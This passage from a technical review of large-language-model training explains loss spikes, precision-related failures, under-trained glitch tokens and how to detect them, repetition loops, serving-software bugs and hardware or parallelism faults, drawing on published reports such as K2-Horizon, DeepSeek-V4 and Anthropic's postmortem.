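All three made training more stable. The third stayed stable at the highest learning rate, 0.3, where every version with an AdamW head failed, even with extra tuning. It needed momentum of 0.99 because the rows for rare tokens move very slowly without Adam's rescaling. In the 28-million-parameter models, each remedy prevented the late failure in all five seeds and kept the rounding error low. But each also limited the logits, so these results alone could not show whether limiting the logits or reducing the rounding error mattered. The 32-bit runs separate these two effects.

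The SGD head stayed stable when stored in 16 bits, but it reached a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies, and the gap opened early in training. Keeping the head in 32 bits is the most direct remedy, but it adds the most overhead because it slows one of the model's largest matrix multiplications and doubles the memory for the logits.

They also tried a corrected loss function from other researchers, which stops rounding from unbalancing the gradients when the model is very confident. With BF16 mixed, no run failed within 16 billion tokens, although the logits and the rounding error kept growing. All five runs with BF16 true still failed, but later. Errors in the loss calculation therefore contribute to the failures, but fixing them doesn't recover the differences lost when the head computes its logits.

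The experiments are strong evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary runs are at risk. With BF16 mixed, the lowest learning rate that failed was 0.03, about 37 times the rate of the smallest *K2-Horizon* model. The researchers also turned off weight decay, which would have delayed the failure. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model had normal weight decay and needed only one rollback, even though it trained on about 5,800 tokens per parameter, ten times the ratio in the 28-million-parameter experiments, so a long run is not enough by itself to cause the failure. However, lowering the precision of the head caused failures at learning rates ten times lower, so a developer who moves the head to a smaller number format may lose much of the safety margin.

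### Fast spikes in the same layer

Chen and colleagues also studied brief spikes, which they produced in models whose normalisation layers had no learned gains. A few tokens caused most of the rise in loss. In the worst case, a 162-million-parameter model should have completed the word "Commandery" but instead gave a logit of 782 to the unrelated fragment "ible". The loss on that token was 610 nats. Replacing the last context token with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 nats.

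Even a token with a loss of 610 nats adds only 0.002 to the average over a batch of 262,144 tokens, so a visible spike requires hundreds of such tokens. Masking the worst 0.2% of tokens, about 500 per batch, removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well. The same tokens were harmless in a slightly different context, so a search for "bad" text would probably miss the cause.

Adding learned gains to the normalisation layers removed the fast spikes in all five matched pairs of runs. Those gains are common in current models, and the *K2-Horizon* models appear to have them, so they probably don't prevent brief spikes in general.

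One comparison from this set suggests that larger models tolerate only lower learning rates. Under AdamW, the 162-million-parameter model first failed to recover at a learning rate of 0.21, and the 404-million-parameter model at 0.175. The evidence is weak because the tested rates were close together and the larger model's results varied widely across seeds.

### Late failures in eight bits

BF16 has coarse spacing but can represent very large numbers. FP8 has coarser spacing and a much smaller range. The largest value in E4M3, one of its two standard forms, is 448. Software therefore multiplies each block of values by a scaling factor before converting it, and a single outlier can erase the smaller values in the block. If the largest value is 4,480, the software has to divide the whole block by 10. An ordinary value of 0.005 then becomes 0.0005 and rounds to zero, because the smallest positive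 number in E4M3 is about 0.002.

*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) distinguishes two ways to choose the scaling factor. Delayed scaling uses the largest values from earlier steps, so it can fail if an outlier grows quickly. Just-in-time scaling measures the current values. Either method may work early in training but stop working once the model has developed large outliers.

An early example was the Llama run by Fishman and colleagues, which diverged after 200 billion tokens. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats it as evidence that reduced precision can cause instability that only emerges later. The paper also reasonably questions whether extra scaling factors make FP8 training equivalent to 16-bit training, or just stable enough to get through the experiments that tested them.

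The FP8 trial in *Apertus* used just-in-time scaling and still failed, so out-of-date scaling factors cannot explain that case. The loss rose by about 0.01 as soon as the team switched formats. The larger rise came much later, with wider swings in the gradient norm. A developer who judged the switch by the first day's loss would have seen only a small, stable increase, alongside a 25% gain in speed.

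The same team later trained more stably in FP8 after changing the order of the normalisation layers, which substantially reduced the large outliers. This fits the argument in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* that other gated layers amplify outliers as SwiGLU does, and that the common practice of normalising the input to each layer does too.

### DeepSeek-V4's safeguards

Recent recipes often limit outliers directly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two large mixture-of-experts models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes clamping the two factors that SwiGLU multiplies. The team restricted the linear component to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no output could exceed 100 in size. Without the clamp, two factors of 50 would give 2,500. The team found that clamping removed the outliers and helped stability without hurting performance.

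*PowLU* (2026) proposes a different activation function, which matches SwiGLU for negative inputs but grows more slowly for large positive ones. In models with 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters, it performed about as well as SwiGLU with or without a clamp.

DeepSeek's second safeguard concerns routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router chooses which experts process each token. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a blog post summarising the technical report, the company found that loss spikes accompanied outliers in the expert layers and that routing amplified these outliers. One plausible explanation is that an outlier changes which experts the router picks, which changes the gradients, and the resulting update produces more outliers.

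To interrupt it, the team delayed the routing. At each step, the experts compute with the current weights, but the router chooses experts using weights saved some steps earlier, so a sudden change in the weights cannot immediately alter the routing. Delayed routing adds about 20% to the training time while it is on, so the system uses it only after a loss spike. The system rolls the run back a short way, trains with delayed routing for a while and then returns to normal training.

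*DeepSeek-V4* reports that using delayed routing after a rollback avoids loss spikes with negligible overall overhead. Since a rollback alone can sometimes clear a spike, a recovery doesn't show how much the delayed routing contributed. Restarting the same checkpoint several times with delayed routing and several times without it would be a fair test.

### Do larger models spike more?

*K2-Horizon* reports spike counts for six models, all measured with the same detector. In the table, "kept" episodes occurred during the steps that led to the final model, and "discarded" episodes occurred on branches that a restart or rollback erased.

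| Model | Peak learning rate | Steps | Kept | Discarded | Kept per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.0008 | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 11 |
| 3.7B | 0.0004 | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 20 |
| 7B | 0.0003 | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 37 |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 36B sparse | 0.0004 | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 375B sparse, phase 1 | 0.00014 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 40 |
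| 375B sparse, phase 2 | 0.00014 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 30 |

The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on identical batches at every step, and the smaller one had four times as many spikes. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion models also shared their batches, and the smaller one had 7.5 times as many. Spikes therefore did not simply increase with model size in these pairs.

Neither pair isolates the effect of size, however. The 7-billion-parameter model trained at twice the learning rate of the 32-billion-parameter one because the team used lower rates for larger models. The comparison therefore contradicts the claim that larger models spike more in practice, but not the finding by Wortsman and colleagues that larger models are less stable at the same learning rate. The larger model's lower rate could be hiding an effect of size.

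The other pair used the same learning rate, batch size, weight decay and network width, so none of these explains the difference. But the 36-billion model is sparse, so although it has nearly ten times as many parameters as the 3.7-billion model, each token passes through only 4.7 billion of them, about a quarter more than in the smaller model. It also has more layers, a different attention design and a gate on the attention output. Its low spike count is good evidence that a large total number of parameters doesn't by itself cause spikes, but this comparison isn't enough to tell which of the other differences helped.

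The remaining rows show that spikes are not confined to small models either. The 375-billion-parameter model had the lowest learning rate and, in its first phase, the most spikes per step. But it also used larger batches, and per trillion tokens it had 12 kept episodes in that phase, compared with 18 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Unlike the four models trained on the shared corpus, it used ordinary normalisation over the full width, which leaves more room for outliers. Its spike rate fell by a quarter in the second phase, although its size and learning rate had not changed. The new data, the discarded optimiser state or the later stage of training could have caused the drop.

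There was only one full run at each size, so the 7-billion-parameter run may also have been unlucky. The detector measures each rise against the model's own noise, so a noisier model needs a larger rise to trigger it. This effect matters most for small episodes and is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference if the peaks were as high as in the largest model.

Because the 7-billion and 32-billion models shared batches, anyone can run another test using the team's released training logs, without training a model. If particular batches cause spikes, the two models should often spike at the same steps. If their spikes were independent and evenly spread, we would expect fewer than one of the 32-billion model's 100 episodes to start within ten steps of one in the 7-billion model. Even ten such coincidences would suggest that the data contributes to the spikes, after allowing for any clustering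 of the spikes.

### Early and late spikes

In K2-V2, the same team's earlier 70-billion-parameter model, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. Among the later runs, only the 0.9-billion-parameter model repeated this pattern, with 91% of its spikes in that period. The share was 43% for the 7-billion model, 46% for the 3.7-billion model and 52% for the 32-billion model, while an even spread would give 40%. These figures count both kept and discarded episodes.

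*K2-Horizon* suggests that the learning rate is the cause. It decreased gradually along a cosine curve for K2-V2 and the 0.9-billion-parameter model, but stayed at its peak until the end of pretraining for the others. The explanation is reasonable, but if the spike rate were simply proportional to the learning rate, about 65% of the 0.9-billion-parameter model's spikes would have occurred in the first 40% of its run. The actual figure was 91%, so either the spike rate falls faster than the learning rate, for example because spikes become rare below some threshold, or there is another cause that fades with time. The 0.9-billion-parameter model also differed from the others in its vocabulary, batch size and training length.

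In the last three stages of mid-training, the 375-billion-parameter model trained at a tenth of its peak learning rate. The detector found ten episodes in 24,500 steps, about the same rate as in the first phase of pretraining. But none exceeded a z of 5.8, compared with a median peak of 17 in that phase. A lower learning rate may reduce the size of spikes more than the number of flags. These stages also used different data and much longer texts, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference.

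### Little warning from the gradient norm

Developers commonly watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient across all parameters, hoping it will rise before the loss does. The *K2-Horizon* team tested this on the 375-billion run by modelling the chance that a spike would begin at each step. The model also accounted for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how often it had been spiking.

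An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the preceding ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps beforehand made no measurable difference. The team cautions that the rise in those last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

Even if the warning were real, it would make a poor alarm. The first phase had 83 kept episodes in 210,000 steps, or about one per 2,500. A rise of two standard deviations multiplies the odds of a spike at the next step by 3.6, to about one in 700. An automatic system that paused at every such rise would nearly always pause when no spike was about to occur.

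The team used gradient clipping, its usual protection, to scale down any gradient whose norm exceeded 1. Clipping acted on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, but didn't prevent the spikes. It shrinks all the gradients in a step by the same factor, so it can't correct a running average that has fallen too low for a few parameters.

The overall gradient norm may be too coarse to reveal changes in individual layers. Bai and colleagues saw gradients in some layers shrink before a spike in their 187-million-parameter model. If a layer contributes 1% of the squared norm, the overall norm falls by only 0.5% when that layer's gradient vanishes. Recording each layer's norm adds little overhead and would reveal the change. Slower failures leave more time for detection. The average output logit can drift for billions of tokens before the loss rises. Developers can log it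 and the largest attention logit in each layer from the first day of the run.

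## Degenerate outputs triggered by particular tokens

Some faults don't show up in the training loss because the text that would expose them is missing from the training data. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described a set of vocabulary entries that made OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave abnormally. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space, it answered "distribute". Other entries led to evasive answers or insults. The problem persisted in GPT-4, which turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*.

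Many of the entries also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. A reader commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* said that ordinary prompts did this too, apparently because low-precision arithmetic let a likely token's probability shift by about 1% between calls. A shift that small changes the answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. Near-ties are presumably more common when the model's prediction is uncertain, so the varying answers were probably a side effect of that uncertainty.

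### A vocabulary built on different text

Developers set the vocabulary before training, usually with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts from single bytes or characters, counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new entry. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. An entry only has to be common in that sample, so if the developers train the model on other text, or filter the text more strictly, some entries may never appear in the training data.

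SolidGoldMagikarp is a Reddit username. Readers of the original post found it, along with several other glitch tokens, in a list of the most active members of r/counting, a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology* traces " davidjl" to davidjl123, who is on the same list with 163,477 posts. Most likely, the text used to build the tokeniser contained this material but the model's training text mostly did not.

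*Glitch token catalog (almost a full clear)* checked how often tokens appear in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Most known glitch tokens were rare there, and most of the rarest tokens the author tested behaved as glitch tokens. There were exceptions, so rarity doesn't explain every case.

A single document can create a vocabulary entry. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the public data behind StarCoder2, a family of code models, and traced several Swiss German entries to one source file that lists solutions to a word game.

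Even when the sample matches the training text perfectly, BPE also produces some rare entries. *LiteToken* (2026) calls them intermediate merge residues. To build an entry for " TheNitromeFan", another username, the algorithm first had to build " TheNitrome". The tokeniser uses the longer entry whenever the full name appears, so the model hardly ever sees the shorter one. Large vocabularies contain more of these residues.

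### What training does to an unseen entry

Each vocabulary entry has an input vector, which the model receives when the token appears in the text, and a row of output weights, which is used to compute the token's logit. In many models, the two are separate parameters.

The loss has no gradient with respect to the input vector of a token that never appears. AdamW's running averages for that vector stay at zero, and so does its update. Weight decay, if the developers apply it to the input vectors, is all that remains. It shrinks the vector by the usual fraction ηλ (learning rate times decay strength) at every step, so after n steps the fraction left is

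(1 − ηλ)^n ≈ e^(−ηλn)

The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon run used η = 0.00015 and λ = 0.06. With these settings, 91% of the vector is left after 10,000 steps and about 0.005% after 1.1 million steps.

The length of the run therefore changes what the model receives. When the first layer normalises its input, it adds a small constant, often one millionth, to the mean square. Suppose the vector's entries started at about 0.02. After 10,000 steps they are still about 0.018, so normalisation brings them up to about 1 and the layer gets a full-strength vector in a random direction. After 1.1 million steps they are about 0.000001, the constant dominates, and the normalised entries are only about 0.001. The model then gets almost nothing at that position. One ChatGPT user reported a failure that looks like this. After asking "What is 龍喚士?", the user told ChatGPT to repeat the question, and it replied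 "What is?" (OpenAI has not published the training settings, so this is only suggestive.)

An unseen token's output row does get a gradient, (p_i − y_i)h, the same one that causes output-logit drift. The label y_i is always 0 for an unseen token, so every update pushes the row away from the model's final internal vector h and lowers the token's logit. The gradient shrinks with the predicted probability p_i, but AdamW's rescaling keeps the row moving. The output rows of unseen tokens all get nearly the same pushes, so they end up pointing in nearly the same direction. The model can then neither process an unseen token properly as input nor produce it as output, which is why a request to repeat it fails so reliably.

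GPT-2 uses tied embeddings, meaning each token has the same vector for input and output. Training updates from the output side therefore also change the token's input embedding, so it doesn't shrink toward zero.

Most of the troublesome entries are rare in the training data rather than absent, so a longer run can help the model learn them. An entry that occurs once in 10 billion tokens will probably never appear in a small run of 2 billion tokens, but it will appear about 2,200 times in a run of 22 trillion. A large batch, however, makes the updates for rare entries smaller. The loss is an average over the batch, so a token that occurs once in a batch of 19.9 million tokens has its gradient divided by 19.9 million. If its gradient before averaging was 0.01 per weight, it becomes 5 × 10^(−10), well below AdamW's usual epsilon of 10^(−8), and the update will be far smaller than normal. With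 half a million tokens per batch, epsilon would matter much less. This follows from the formula, but an experiment would have to show how much it matters in practice.

### Finding the bad entries

Land and Bartolo turned these effects into a three-step search.

The first step is to decode each vocabulary entry into text and encode that text again. If the tokeniser returns a different entry, ordinary text can never produce the original one. In the vocabulary of Cohere's Command R models, this step found more than 1,400 manually added emoji that the tokeniser could not produce. Such entries waste space but rarely do harm, since ordinary input never produces them.

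The second step ranks the remaining entries by how untrained they look. If the input and output vectors are separate, the length of the input vector is enough, because unseen vectors are short. If they are tied, the method needs a few entries that are certain to be unused, such as those for byte values that never occur in valid text. It averages their output vectors to get a reference vector u, and computes the cosine distance of every other entry:

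C_i = 1 − (e_i · u) / (|e_i| |u|)

A distance near 0 means that the entry points the same way as the unused ones.

In the third step, they take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and try to make the model produce each token. They use three very repetitive prompts, one of which repeats the token many times and leaves the model to continue. A trained token gets a high probability in at least one of them. If a token's probability stays below 1% in all three, they count it as confirmed to be undertrained.

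In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, the method's ranking of tokens followed how often each one occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. Prompting the model with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 bad ones. Prompting it with only the top-ranked 2% confirmed 175 of those, or about nine in ten.

The length of the input vector does not reliably identify unseen tokens in every model. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on these vectors, so those of unseen tokens kept their initial length, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output vectors instead. A short test run raises a similar problem, because an unseen token's vector that has lost only 9% of its length stands out only if the trained vectors have grown. Land and Bartolo still recommend checking small test runs, and the output vectors should make that possible.

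Searching for these tokens through the model's behaviour avoids assumptions about its weights. *GlitchMiner*, by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), prompts a model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of its prediction, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is high when the probability is spread over many answers. The program uses the gradient of the entropy to estimate which nearby vocabulary entries would give higher entropy, tests the most promising ones and continues from there. This finds tokens that leave the model uncertain, but it could miss a token for which the model gives one wrong answer a probability of 99%, because the entropy is then very low.

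For a developer who has the training data, it is easier to count how often each vocabulary entry occurs in the tokenised text. This requires no model and can be done before training, so under-trained tokens are one of the few failures in large models that developers can predict without a training run of any size.

### Larger models, larger vocabularies

Land and Bartolo tested several pairs of models that share a vocabulary but differ in size. The table gives the number of confirmed entries.

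| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.4B and 1.5B) | 49 | 67 |
| Llama 2 (7B and 70B) | 20 | 32 |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 556 | 462 |
| Command R (35B and 104B) | 306 | 75 |
| Gemma (2B and 7B) | 3,161 | 800 |

The count rises with model size in two families and falls in three, so size alone does not determine the count. The large drop in Gemma is hard to interpret because Google trained the 7-billion-parameter model on at least twice as much text as the smaller one. Larger models may also be better at copying an unfamiliar token from the prompt, which would lower the count even if their vectors were no better trained.

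The match between vocabulary and training text appears to matter much more. Pythia and OLMo have nearly the same number of parameters and nearly the same vocabulary. Pythia was trained on the corpus that the vocabulary was built from and has 14 confirmed entries, while OLMo was trained on other text and has 178. GPT-J, with 200 confirmed entries, and Phi-2, with 103, both reuse GPT-2's vocabulary. The entry for " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails the check in both models but passes it in GPT-2.

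*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures under a much broader definition, which counts an entry as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this measure, glitch tokens make up 17.2% of the vocabulary in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 12.4% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In Google's Gemma 4, they make up 18.4% in the small E4B model and 13.8% in the 31-billion-parameter one.

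Most of that improvement comes from spelling and counting, which larger models are better at. On repetition alone, the larger Llama fails on 14% fewer entries than the smaller one, and the larger Gemma on 7% fewer. Under the full definition, the reductions are 28% and 25%. The repetition test flags about 9% of the smaller Llama's vocabulary, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 0.4% for an earlier Llama with a vocabulary of the same size. Tang and colleagues require an exact copy in response to a single instruction, so many of the failures they count probably involve tokens that appeared often enough in training.

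Model size also has an indirect effect, because developers tend to give larger models larger vocabularies. The 0.9-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model has a vocabulary of 64,256 entries, while the larger models in the family have 250,624. Testing the smallest model could not have revealed an untrained entry that existed only in the larger vocabulary. Small trial runs therefore need to use the production vocabulary to expose such entries.

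### Repair by spelling the token differently

The simplest repair is to stop the tokeniser from producing the glitch token, so that the model gets the same text in smaller, better-trained pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this first by deleting the merge rules for every glitch token. In the smaller Llama, this fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, and the overall failure rate rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. The tokeniser also needed the deleted rules to build other words. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8, for example, it builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", and without that token it splits the word into three unfamiliar pieces.

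GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens after tokenisation, without changing the tokeniser. For each glitch token, it lists the ways to spell the same bytes using vocabulary entries that passed the three tests. It ranks these spellings with a score that takes little compute, then tries up to eight of them in full prompts. It stores the best one in a lookup table only if that spelling also passes four new prompts. In use, the software replaces each token that has a stored spelling.

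Across ten models, this method fixed 85% of the glitch tokens and reduced the average failure rate from 14.9% to 2.3%. The best earlier method, which adds a small trained component to the model, fixed 71%. The new method never modifies normal tokens, so none of them got worse. Accuracy on questions about neighbouring tokens changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is better evidence that the method does no harm.

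Some of the gain may come simply from cutting the string into short pieces, which makes it easier to spell whether or not the original entry was faulty. But the method also fixed 82% of the entries that had failed the repetition test, so easier spelling can't be the main explanation. In separate tests on 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models, accuracy at answering questions, copying text and completing code rose from 45% to 68%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong.

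The fix rate rose with model size, from 85% to 91% for the two Llama models and from 80.5% to 89% for the two Gemma models, which suggests that larger models handle unusual spellings of familiar text better. The method cannot help where no alternative spelling exists, as with 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8. The table also has to be rebuilt whenever the weights change, which took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight processors.

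### Repeated tokens and attention sinks

Repeating an ordinary word many times can also lead a model to produce degenerate output. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began to write other text, sometimes memorised from its training data. Because the word is common, an under-trained token can't be the cause.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute all of its attention, even when nothing in the text is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, which becomes the sink. To do so, they have to identify the first token, and the mechanism they use for this fails when a token is repeated many times.

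The reason is visible in the formula for the first attention layer. The output at position t is a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and all earlier ones:

o_t = Σ a_(t,s) · v_s, with Σ a_(t,s) = 1

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. If the text consists of one token repeated, every token has the same value vector, and the weighted average equals that vector whatever the weights are. In most current models, position affects only the weights, so the hundredth copy has the same output as the first. Later layers then treat many positions as sinks, and attention that should go to one position is spread across many.

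Real prompts begin with other text, so the effect builds up gradually. Suppose 20 ordinary tokens come before the repetition and each token gets equal attention. After 10 copies, the repeated token receives a third of the attention, and after 1,000 copies it receives 98%. That fits with the failure appearing only after a long repetition.

Yona and colleagues located the circuit that marks the first token and showed that a targeted change to it prevents the failure without harming the model's general performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between sinks and failures. The derivation does not involve the network's width or depth, so a larger model whose sink forms in the same way should fail too. Context length matters more than model size here, because a longer context can hold more copies of the repeated token.

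### Loops in the K2-Horizon models

Models also get stuck in repetition without being asked to repeat anything. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model becomes likely to copy it again. If each cycle has a 99% chance of leading to another, the loop lasts about 100 cycles on average.

The K2-Horizon team found that their 3.7-billion and 7-billion-parameter models were prone to such loops in long outputs, and they attribute this to extensive training on long tasks. They added a short stage of Final Token Preference Optimization. Like other preference training, it uses pairs of continuations and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, but it works on the last token of a partial text. The team took the pairs from the models' own loops. They report that this stage removed nearly all runaway outputs and left standard benchmark scores unchanged. The largest gains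 came on tasks with many steps, where a single runaway output can stall the attempt.

Long outputs give a loop more chances to start. If a loop starts on average once per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.1% chance of containing one. The chance rises to 39% for a 500,000-token answer, the limit the team set for some of its tests. A developer who tests a model of any size only on short answers could easily miss the problem.

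The team regards loops as a weakness of small models, but does not publish comparable rates for the whole family. Its 375-billion-parameter model had a different kind of loop. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark that has models work in a live terminal, it often tried to interrupt a program that was merely slow. The team counted a loop when at least five consecutive turns contained a command to interrupt, exit or kill a program.

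| Stage of training | Trials with a loop | Turns within loops that exactly repeat the previous commands |
|---|---|---|
| End of mid-training | 12.9% | 61.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| After the first phase of supervised fine-tuning | below 1% | not reported |

Reinforcement learning changed what the loops looked like but hardly affected how often they occurred. After training, a monitor that searched for identical commands would have missed the loops.

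Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour removed the loops. The team suggests that the model had never learned to wait. The terminal examples from the last stage of mid-training included 446 turns that followed unchanged output, and waiting was not the correct response in any of them. In the fine-tuning examples, the model waited in 70% of such turns. The explanation is convincing, although the fine-tuning data differed in other ways and the team did not train a version without the waiting examples. It also suggests that more parameters would not have helped, since the necessary behaviour was missing from the data.

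### The same symptoms from serving software

Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, including a bug report about ChatGPT repeating tokens in an endless loop. Outside observers cannot tell whether such a loop comes from a bad vocabulary entry, behavior learned in training, or the serving software that runs the finished model for users.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a model with intact weights can produce corrupted text. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that ran its Claude models on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus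 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Customers who used the models through other companies' platforms were not affected.

A second fault from the same days affected the choice of the next token, which software often restricts to the most likely candidates. On the TPUs, parts of the calculation ran at different precisions and could give different results for which token was the most likely, so the best candidate was sometimes dropped. For example, suppose the two highest logits are 20.05 and 20.00, and the software keeps every token whose logit is at least as high as the maximum. If it computes the maximum in 32 bits, the threshold is 20.05. But if it compares this with logits stored in BF16, where neighbouring values around 20 are 0.125 apart, the top logit has been rounded to 20.00, which is below the threshold, so the best token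 is excluded.

Anthropic had worked around this problem months earlier. When its engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a separate bug in a fast approximate method of finding the top candidates. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behaviour also changed depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were on. The company moved to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

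Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When it does, a benchmark that grades only the final answer would record no error. Since the incident, Anthropic has tested for unexpected characters when it deploys new software, which is a much more direct check.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had a similar symptom at almost the same time. In August 2025, users reported that the Chinese character 极, meaning "extreme", appeared at random in unrelated text and in code. The character is very common, so its token was not under-trained. Users saw it on several companies' servers as well as DeepSeek's own, which makes the weights the more likely source. The corrupted characters in Claude, by contrast, were confined to particular servers and dates. In September, DeepSeek released new weights, named V3.1-Terminus, which it said reduced stray characters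 and the mixing of Chinese and English.

The evidence is weaker than for Claude because DeepSeek did not explain the cause with that release. Different companies may also use the same open-source serving software or the same converted copy of the weights, in which case a shared bug could have appeared at all of them at once.

### Separating the causes

The following tests begin with the ones that rule out the most for the least work.

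1. Save the exact token IDs that the model received and replay them on the same weights in a separate, simpler program, one request at a time and always choosing the most likely token. If the bad output disappears over repeated trials, the serving software is the main suspect. If it persists, the fault is in the weights or the vocabulary.
2. Compare the saved IDs with those that the training tokeniser produces from the same text. A difference means that the serving software prepares the input wrongly, and the model may be behaving as well as it can.
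3. Replace a suspicious token in the input with other entries that spell the same bytes, as GlitchPatch does. If the output becomes normal, the original entry is probably under-trained, and its count in the training data should confirm it. If the string causes the same trouble in any spelling, the model has learned something odd about the string itself.
4. For a stray token in the output, record the probabilities just before the software chose it. If the token had a probability of one in a billion, the step that selects tokens is at fault. If its probability was high in production but low in the simpler program, the error occurred earlier in the calculation. A high probability in both programs suggests a habit learned in training.
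5. Run earlier checkpoints on the same input. A learned habit should be absent before some stage of training, and the data from that stage is the place to look, as with the K2-Horizon interrupt loops. An entry that never occurs in the data will be bad at every checkpoint.

The first test can miss an intermittent fault. If the fault affects one answer in 2,000, then 1,000 replays have a 61% chance of not reproducing it. Replaying one request at a time can also hide a bug that depends on batch size, such as Anthropic's. The developer should repeat the test in the production software with different batch sizes and on different machines. The weights stay the same, so if the error rate changes by more than chance would explain, the serving software is at least part of the cause.

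## Faults in machines and training code

During training, a faulty machine or a bug in the code can change a model's weights, whereas faulty serving software corrupts only its output. Large runs are more exposed to machine faults and bugs because they give rare hardware errors more chances to occur and use code that never runs when a whole model fits on one device.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such hardware errors occurred in training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Over 35 million GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation in training), the researchers found 18 incidents in which a GPU gave a wrong result without raising an error, or about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days on average, while a test on eight GPUs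 would have one about every 28 years. These averages are a rough guide, because the researchers traced the errors to 13 defective GPUs, and a small test that happened to include one of them could fail repeatedly.

### How developers split a model

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process part of the batch. The copies then average their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights stay identical. If one copy is too large for a single GPU, developers can also use tensor parallelism, which splits individual weight matrices. With two GPUs, each computes half of a layer's internal values, and the software adds their partial results to get the layer's output. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs.

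Large training runs usually combine several methods of dividing work among GPUs. Engineers call each worker process, normally one per GPU, a rank. A test on one GPU never runs the code that divides the matrices or combines the results, so it can't reveal a bug in that code, however long the test runs.

### The SmolLM3 restart

SmolLM3 is an open model with 3 billion parameters from Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open AI models. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the company trained it on 11 trillion tokens with 384 GPUs over 24 days. Each eight-GPU machine held four copies of the model, and each copy used two GPUs, for a total of 192 copies.

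Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes several faults that appeared only after the full run began. Within hours, training speed dropped sharply. Overloaded storage was part of the cause, but the drops continued after the team moved the data. The team could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. The drops became smaller when the team reduced the planned number of steps from 3 million to 32,000, because the software that loaded the data was building an index that grew with that number.

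The team switched to another data loader, which made the loss noisier. The new loader read each document's sequences in order, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. The team fixed this by shuffling the sequences, then relaunched the run.

For two days training looked normal, with the loss falling and benchmark scores rising. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the scores with those of SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion parameters, at the same point in its training. The new model scored worse, even though it was nearly twice as large and had a better data mixture. Comparing losses would have been unreliable because the two models used different tokenisers and data.

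The team had already tested its changes to the architecture and data, so it looked for untested differences in the training software. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM3 used because each copy of the model needed two GPUs. SmolLM2 fitted on one GPU and had trained without it.

They tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which could run with or without tensor parallelism. They trained it once each way, using SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings. The tensor-parallel version had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The team then examined the code, compared the weights from the two runs, and found that the tensor-parallel ranks had all used the same random seed, so the parts of each divided matrix had started with correlated weights.

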